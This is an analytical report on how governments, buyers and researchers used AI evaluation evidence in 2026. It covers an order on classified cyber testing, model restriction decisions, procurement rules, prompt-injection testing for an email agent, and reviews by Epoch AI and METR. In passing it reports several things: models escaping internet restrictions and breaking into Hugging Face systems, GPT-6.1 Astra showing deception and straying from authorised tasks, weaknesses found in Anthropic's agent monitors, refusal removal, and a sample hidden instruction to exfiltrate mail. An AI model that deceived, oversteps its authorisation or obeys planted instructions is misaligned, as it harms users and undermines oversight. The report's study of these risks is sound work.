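President Trump's order followed a dispute about how long the government should have to examine a model. PBS reported that on 21 May he declined to sign an earlier version. That version allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly dropped his opposition when the period fell to 30 days.

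The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The framework would let developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get it early.

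The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those partners. Public release could come considerably later, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, so CAISI has no guaranteed role, although it has published methods and existing testing agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classifying the process may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. The framework is still unpublished.

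The tests cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or reliability in ordinary work.

The order rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it also preserves departments' existing legal powers, so Commerce can still use its authority over exports, and it did so ten days later.

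The Brennan Center notes that the order also leaves open what happens if the 30 days run out before testing ends, or if officials and the developer disagree about a fix. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would know that the same government awards contracts, controls exports and had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude.

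### Four decisions in 2026

The order describes for developers how the process is meant to work, but four decisions from the same year better show which evidence influenced companies and officials in practice.

| Decision | Evidence and its author | Timing of the evidence | Result | Published government report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | Mainly Anthropic's own cyber tests | Before the model's announcement | Access for selected organisations only | UK AISI's, after the announcement |
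| Commerce Department restricts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Apparently a warning from another company | Within days of launch | Anthropic takes both models offline | None before the directive |
| White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, June | Government previews of the model | Before release | About 20 approved customers at first | UK AISI's results on cheating, in July |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Before the planned October release | No release | None before the decision |

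In each of these cases, the decision came before any government published an evaluation of the model. UK AISI published results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 after the decisions about them.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cyber abilities. Unpublished government tests may also have contributed, since the company took outside testers' results into account. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and the Trump administration initially sought to limit access, but does not specify what evidence officials used. UK AISI's report came too late to have caused the restriction, but it gave outsiders an independent check on Anthropic's claims and could have supported keeping the restriction in place.

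**Claude Fable 5.** This restriction has the weakest public evidence of the four. On 12 June, a bureau of the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center says this was "apparently" because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. It also dates Mythos 5 to April, but the model that came out then was the earlier Mythos Preview. The government's classified testing process did not yet exist at the time of the directive.

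Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

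Stamos's judgement deserves to be taken seriously, but officials may have had information he had not seen. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", so officials evidently thought there was a problem to fix. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, the version for general users, remained offline. Officials were apparently more worried about who could use the technology than about which model was more capable. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the loophole justified shutting out every customer for two weeks.

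Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its unnamed source said officials had been able to preview the model's abilities and intervened because it had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

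OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement becoming permanent. It said GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. The government reached a different conclusion, and its view prevailed for a time even though it had only made a request. The benchmarks and tests behind that view are not public, so readers cannot judge which side had the better case.

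Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving the model went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

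This is the clearest of the four cases in which alignment results stopped a release, and the government played no visible part in it. Developers' own tests deserve some credit for that, but the public learned about the results from a newspaper. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company that shelves a model has no duty to publish the evidence that stopped it, even though that evidence would help other developers who might run into the same problem.

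### Government reports as approvals

Timing alone makes it unlikely that a published government evaluation means officials have cleared the model for use, though a company may read it that way. The government reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra all came out between one and four weeks after the model's release.

The testing bodies do not present their work as certification. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. The bodies' reports also include caveats that would not belong in a certificate. For example, CAISI described its first DeepSeek results as preliminary.

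The claim is more plausible for government tests that stay private. A developer that knows officials are examining its model may hold it back until they are satisfied, whatever the law requires. That is roughly what happened with GPT-5.6, and Axios's source used the word "approved". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

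But even private testing does not always determine whether a model is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak and could not check the final safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without a UK test. Political officials, rather than a testing body, approved GPT-5.6, and no published threshold tied their approval to the test results.

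An official or buyer should therefore write that a government body "tested" a model and state what it found, without calling the model "approved" or "cleared". A developer has a further reason to avoid those words, since telling the public that a government had approved its model as safe from catastrophic misuse, when the government had only run some tests, could be misleading under SB 53.

### Who can stop a release

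The developer can always decide not to release a model. Among governments, the European Commission has the clearest power over models on its market, because it can require corrective measures and withdraw a model. This power applies mostly after release, since developers do not have to wait for the AI Office to approve a Model Report.

In the United States, the Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a model. These controls can stop a release altogether, even though they don't formally restrict American users, because a company may be unable or unwilling to sort its users by nationality within days. The White House can ask for a delay, but the June order gives it no authority to require one.

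The states' main power is to impose fines. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, since large developers there will need a current disclosure statement on file before they can deploy a frontier model. But the statement contains details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and no test results. In the engrossed Illinois bill, the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

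CAISI and UK AISI cannot stop a release, but they can influence one by telling the developer about problems early enough for it to act, or by giving evidence to officials who can stop it. Readers usually cannot see either happen, so the lack of a visible effect does not prove that a government test was ignored.

### Risks that arise before release

A developer's staff and internal agents may use a model for weeks before anyone outside the company can. Charnock and colleagues argue that testing a finished model through an external interface gives little information about this period. They cite an incident during internal testing, before there was any release to approve, in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

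One proposal is embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

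The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so buyers and researchers will not see them.

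## How buyers use the evidence

A buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor supplies evidence, though it cannot stop a release. The US federal government has demanded such evidence in writing. Private companies can set their own terms, but many now run models they downloaded for free, without dealing with a vendor.

### What federal agencies must request

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing rules for US agencies, issued a memo on large language models titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). It requires agencies to request four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, "Model, System, and/or Data Cards", user resources such as tutorials, and a way for users to report bad outputs. One type of card is enough, and OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three.

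The OMB memo carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so it is meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral. A system card may help little with that. The GPT-5.5 card, for example, would meet the memo's request but has only one evaluation of bias. An agency could receive a great deal of evidence about cyberattacks and very little about truthfulness or political neutrality.

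Agencies can ask for more information if the planned use requires it. OMB suggests requesting the vendor's bias tests and methods, its accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions, and details of any training done outside the United States. A reseller may also have to disclose filters or instructions it has added to someone else's model. Agencies should make the main requirements material to payment so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

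Every evaluation on OMB's list is the vendor's own, so an agency could follow the memo in full without reading a CAISI report. The agency may use the vendor's disclosures more broadly when it compares offers, but only if its request for bids included the relevant criteria. An agency buying an email assistant should therefore decide before it invites bids whether resistance to malicious emails will count in the comparison.

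Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that has long pressed OMB for stricter rules, criticises the memo for setting no minimum level of detail. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card and whose updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". A vendor could therefore supply a card that omits bias, the memo's main subject.

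Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate themselves under M-26-04, whereas an earlier OMB memo, M-25-22, required independent evaluation. The objection is a little too strong, because OMB describes M-26-04 as a complement to the earlier memo, so the older requirement presumably still applies. But an official working only from M-26-04 would not learn of that requirement. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who all wanted independent evaluations and wanted vendors to disclose risks before purchase.

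The rules are weaker for contracts that agencies had already signed. Agencies should add the new terms "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. xAI's 18-month contract dates from September 2025, so that deadline could fall as late as the spring of 2027. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### Models that arrive without a vendor

OMB exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, although it wants agencies to check these models themselves before use. The exemption is practical because there may be no vendor to ask, but it also covers many of the least documented models.

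The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and the count weights minor variants and flagship models equally. Still, a buyer looking for a Chinese model's safety card will probably not find one.

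American companies use these models anyway. On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on computing for each of 25 Chinese model families it deployed. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one,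 so neither had the usual opportunity to demand documents when signing a contract.

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer could have read every government report on Moonshot's models without knowing that the reports applied to Cursor. A buyer's first question to any vendor of an AI product is therefore which model the product is built on. OMB requires agencies to request information about models inside other software.

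### What the House chairmen recommend

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. Either would have helped Cursor's customers. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The federal ban would have a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny.

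These proposals are not yet binding, but part of the ban is already in place for DeepSeek. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned the company's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Officials at those agencies therefore no longer need to weigh DeepSeek's test scores.

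The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said it could take up to six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system, but it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

In the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen write that NIST identified the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The model is probably GLM-5.3. They also write that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Bot Mutiny reports that doing so, at an estimated cost of $4,400, lowered the refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

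Those findings matter to a government worried about who might attack it, but much less to a company like Airbnb, which needs to know whether its own copy of a model will serve customers properly. A model that is dangerous in an attacker's hands may be safe in a customer service department, and the reverse is also possible.

The chairmen's better argument for buyers is that ordinary tests can miss some problems. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A standard software test would miss this effect because it contains no such topics. A buyer could add them to its own tests, but would still miss any triggers it hadn't thought of. This is a reasonable ground for caution in a power station, but a weaker one for banning a model from low-risk work such as summarising restaurant menus.

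Testing also reveals differences between models that a ban by country ignores. CNAS (2026), an American think tank that favours building up evidence on these models, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models by August and described Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak". Resistance to agent hijacking varies more. DeepSeek's models did badly in CAISI's 2025 tests, while GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026.

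### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

A buyer who wants a neutral test might look to the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that NIST started in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), researchers test models on data that it keeps private, which deals with contamination. The data, measures and scoring are the same for every participant, which deals with the differences in set-up that made DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores hard to compare.

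AITE, NIST's voluntary AI evaluation, will not yet help most companies. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, all for models that interpret images. More tasks are planned. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part. A hospital or police department that buys image analysis has reason to watch for the results, but the first tasks will not help a company choose an email agent.

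NIST also seems to want to know what buyers need. In August it invited comments on a draft publication, AI 200-2, from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists and business decision-makers. A buyer who has struggled with a missing sample size or an unnamed checkpoint could help by sending in the example.

### Choosing a model for an email agent

Suppose the company that was considering a coding agent also wants an agent to read its staff's email and calendars, draft replies and book meetings. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send this agent text. An attacker might send a meeting invitation with a hidden instruction to forward the employee's last ten messages to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker has hijacked it without needing to break into the company's systems.

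The company is choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which would keep its mail in-house, and using GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's service.

Z.ai published nothing on agent security, so the main evidence on GLM-5.2 is CAISI's hijacking tests, in which no public attack succeeded. CAISI ran them on HijackEval, a private benchmark set in a simulated office, and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task in part or in full.

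The public attacks covered 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three routes (email, calendar and documents). For each combination, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of the 31 attacks, then measured that attack on another set, much as a real attacker would practise before striking.

GLM-5.2's perfect record against published attacks is a good result, but Z.ai could have trained the model against those attacks, as any careful developer would, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unpublished ones. In CAISI's second test, which used newly devised attacks, GLM-5.2 ranked between the other open-weight models and the American closed ones. That test covered only one attacker task and one route, with five runs per model, and CAISI hedges its conclusion with "appeared" and "probably".

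The company has OpenAI's prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, which is 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose roughly 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. GPT-5.4 would then have an 82% chance of resisting all of 100 independent attacks of this kind, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

The results don't show that GLM-5.2, which resisted every attack, is safer than GPT-5.5, which failed 3.7% of the time, because the two models faced different attacks in different simulated settings and were scored under different rules. The same model can score 100% against weak attacks and 90% against strong ones. CAISI also doesn't report how many scenarios GLM-5.2's perfect result is based on, so a reader cannot put an upper limit on its failure rate.

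CAISI's second test is the fairer comparison, because it put GLM-5.2 and the American closed models, including GPT-5.5, through the same procedure. This time GPT-5.5 held out longer. That may be partly because OpenAI's filters were switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. The company could narrow the gap by adding its own filters to GLM-5.2.

### How much the safeguard results matter here

The safeguard section of CAISI's report covers misuse by a model's own users, which matters less to this company than misuse by strangers who email it. For example, GLM-5.2 readily answers sensitive biological questions, but that should hardly affect the choice of an assistant that books meetings.

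The cyber results deserve a little more attention, because a dishonest employee or an attacker who hijacked the model might use it to probe the company's network. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during the exploit-writing tasks, which did not sound malicious and ran for up to 300 messages.

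The company should therefore not count on refusals to limit what the agent does inside its network. It can give the agent access only to mail and calendars. It should also confirm that the weights it downloads are Z.ai's originals, since copies with the refusals removed are cheap to make.

Running the model in-house also adds work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, red-team testing and policy enforcement as responsibilities of whoever hosts the model. A small company without security staff might handle these worse than OpenAI would.

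### Cost

CAISI published no cost comparison for GLM-5.2. The closest evidence is from its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model the company might consider as a third option. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's older models more expensive than a comparable American one, so a cost finding can go out of date within months.

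To choose the comparison model, CAISI started with American models and removed any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. This is a defensible way to find a similar product and a hard test for DeepSeek, whose model would probably look even cheaper next to a premium one.

But the filter uses public benchmarks, where V4 Pro looks strongest, so it may have removed cheap American models that would have been adequate for many jobs. It also compares models by price per token, although a model with expensive tokens can cost less overall if it needs fewer of them. And buyers cannot tell from a comparison with a single model whether V4 Pro is good value in the market as a whole.

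The prices themselves explain why the result varied so much between benchmarks. CAISI used the developers' own figures, per million tokens:

| Type of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text it rereads from a stored copy | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text but about a fifth as much for reread text. If the email agent read 20,000 new tokens, reread 80,000 and wrote 2,000 for each job, the job would cost 4.3 cents with V4 Pro and 3.0 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A long coding session with 100,000 new tokens, 5 million reread and 50,000 written would cost 42 cents with V4 Pro and 68 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. These token counts are invented, and real models would use different amounts for the same job, but new text makes up so much of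 an email agent's reading that DeepSeek's price advantage could easily disappear.

CAISI also averaged costs only over tasks that both models solved, but a buyer pays for failed attempts too. If one model costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, each success costs about 5.3 cents. A model that costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time costs about 5.7 cents per success, not counting the time people spend finding and correcting its mistakes.

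The comparison leaves out the PortBench benchmark because CAISI's cost method cannot yet handle its scoring, and the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. More importantly for this company, the prices are for the developers' own services. If the company wants to keep its mail in-house, it will pay for servers and staff instead, and the table doesn't include those costs.

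The company should also budget for switching to another model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The company would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but either change could leave it without an affordable successor.

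### What the company must test itself

No published test used this company's mail system, instructions or permissions, so the company needs to run its own attacks. If the agent resists them all, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of attacks. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The chance of resisting n independent attacks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. About 300 attacks without a success therefore support a failure rate under 1%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 attacks, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

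The result holds only for attacks like those the company tried, and 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to one test than to 300. The company also needs to spread the attacks across the routes an outsider could use. If it tries 100 attacks each through email, calendar and documents, and none succeeds, the result supports an attack success rate under 1% for that mixture, but only under about 3% for any one route.

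Even a good model may fail during the trial. One that fails 0.2% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 attacks. The company should decide how it will respond to a failure before it starts, because adding attacks until the numbers look better makes the confidence level meaningless. If it is willing to tolerate one failure, it should plan for 473 attacks from the start. A model that failed 3.7% of the time, like GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test, would fail about 11 times in 300 attacks, so even a fairly modest trial would expose a problem of that size.

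A percentage also describes random attacks better than determined ones, because an attacker who finds the one trick in a hundred that works will use it every time. The company could have a security tester spend a few days trying to break each candidate and record how many attempts the first success takes. This would be a crude version of CAISI's second test, run on the system the company will use.

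The same trial should include plenty of ordinary mail. Many real emails contain legitimate instructions, such as "please move our call to Thursday", and an agent that ignored all of its mail would resist every attack but fail to carry these out. The company needs to know how often each model follows such instructions correctly.

### Recording the evidence

The company can record its findings in a form with one row for each claim. The last column matters most, because that is where the company assigns a named member of staff to address each gap in someone else's evidence.

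| Claim | Source and date | Version tested | Gap | The company's own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 resisted all public hijacking attacks | CAISI, July 2026 | 8-bit version on CAISI's servers, no added filters | Attacks were already public; number of scenarios not given | 300 varied attacks on the company's own set-up |
| American closed models outlasted GLM-5.2 against new attacks | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 as above; closed models as sold to the public | One attacker task, one route, five runs | A security tester attacks both candidates by all three routes |
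| GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 against prompt injection | OpenAI, April 2026 | OpenAI's offline test set-up | Different attacks from CAISI's; worse than GPT-5.4 | Ask OpenAI which attacks worked, then run the same 300 |
| GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests | CAISI, July 2026 | As in the first row | Never refused exploit development; anyone with the weights can remove refusals | Verify the download and restrict the agent's access |
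| DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | CAISI, May 2026 | Developers' token prices | One comparison model; failed tasks not counted | Price 100 real email jobs, including failures and hosting |

A buyer needs to recheck a row whenever the vendor changes the model. OMB similarly suggests that agencies consider asking vendors for updated disclosures when new features arrive. A private buyer can require these updates in its contract with OpenAI, but if it uses downloaded weights, it has to track changes itself.

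On the published evidence, GPT-5.5 is the better starting point if the company is willing to send its mail to OpenAI, because it held out longer than GLM-5.2 against the new attacks in CAISI's second test. If the mail has to stay in-house, GLM-5.2 has better evidence supporting it than the other open-weight models in CAISI's report. With either model, the company should let the agent draft messages but require a person to approve anything sent outside the company, at least until it has finished running its own 300 attacks.

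## How researchers check and combine the evidence

The company with the email agent can settle many of its doubts by running its own attacks. A legislator or journalist checking a developer's claims usually can't, so they depend on researchers who compare the published results or persuade the developer to show them its records.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in cyber ability. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) checks both views against the public evidence. It distinguishes between two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting that flaw to make the software do something unauthorised.

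To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, adapting the method behind its general index of AI capabilities. It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had a score that the trend would have reached around November. This put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of the gap between them is less certain because the intervals overlap.

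The sceptics had some reason for doubt. Some benchmark results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which performed very similarly to GPT-5.5, and not from the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. The gap between the two models became visible once harder tests were available.

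Epoch AI made many small judgements in building the index. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of them allow a complete attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum, so a model that exploited 292 flaws would score 50% instead of 33%. Epoch AI reports that its results hold for any maximum of 50% or more. The index also mixes single-attempt scores with OpenAI's pass@12 and pass@16 scores. This does little harm as long as every model on a given benchmark was scored the same way, because allowing more attempts then makes the benchmark look easier for all of them.

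Epoch AI could not build a similar index of models' ability to find flaws, because every benchmark of that ability was saturated. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, its programme for helping selected organisations secure their software. The organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder, and older models might have found many of the same ones.

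The best evidence for that possibility comes from curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But a single library with few flaws left to find cannot settle the question. A better test would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

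| Epoch AI's conclusion | Main evidence | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws | The index, above all ExploitGym, ExploitBench, UK AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench | Benchmark makers, UK AISI and, for SCONE-Bench, Anthropic |
| It takes full control of a program far more often than earlier models | Tests on real software | Anthropic |
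| Its practical gain in finding flaws is unclear | Flaw counts, the curl result, and a startup's claim that small open models recognise some of the same flaws | Software makers and an outside company |
| It raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better by severity | Reports from early users | Partners in Anthropic's programme and curl's maintainers |

The first conclusion is the safest, since it does not depend on Anthropic's word alone. The last conclusion is weaker. Curl's maintainers said there were few false alarms, but four out of five reports is a high proportion.

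### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR had access to much more than the public evidence Epoch AI used when it examined whether Anthropic was developing its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

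METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks that software or a language model can grade, so the estimate may not hold for messier work. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

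Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look larger than it was.

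METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, but one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

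METR saw scores for unreleased models and learned when each had become available to most employees. This access let it track progress that release dates alone would not have shown.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two times and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement is literally true of that figure, but "about twice as fast" would have told readers more.

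METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

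In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

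### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

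METR partly made up for what it left out by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the published benchmark analysis alone gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is barely an acceleration. Narrowing that range to "about twice" depends partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the chair of the House of Commons business committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

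Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it other reasons to control what investors learned. Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Research speed may be more commercially sensitive than that risk.

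### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inside reviewers also need employees who feel able to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

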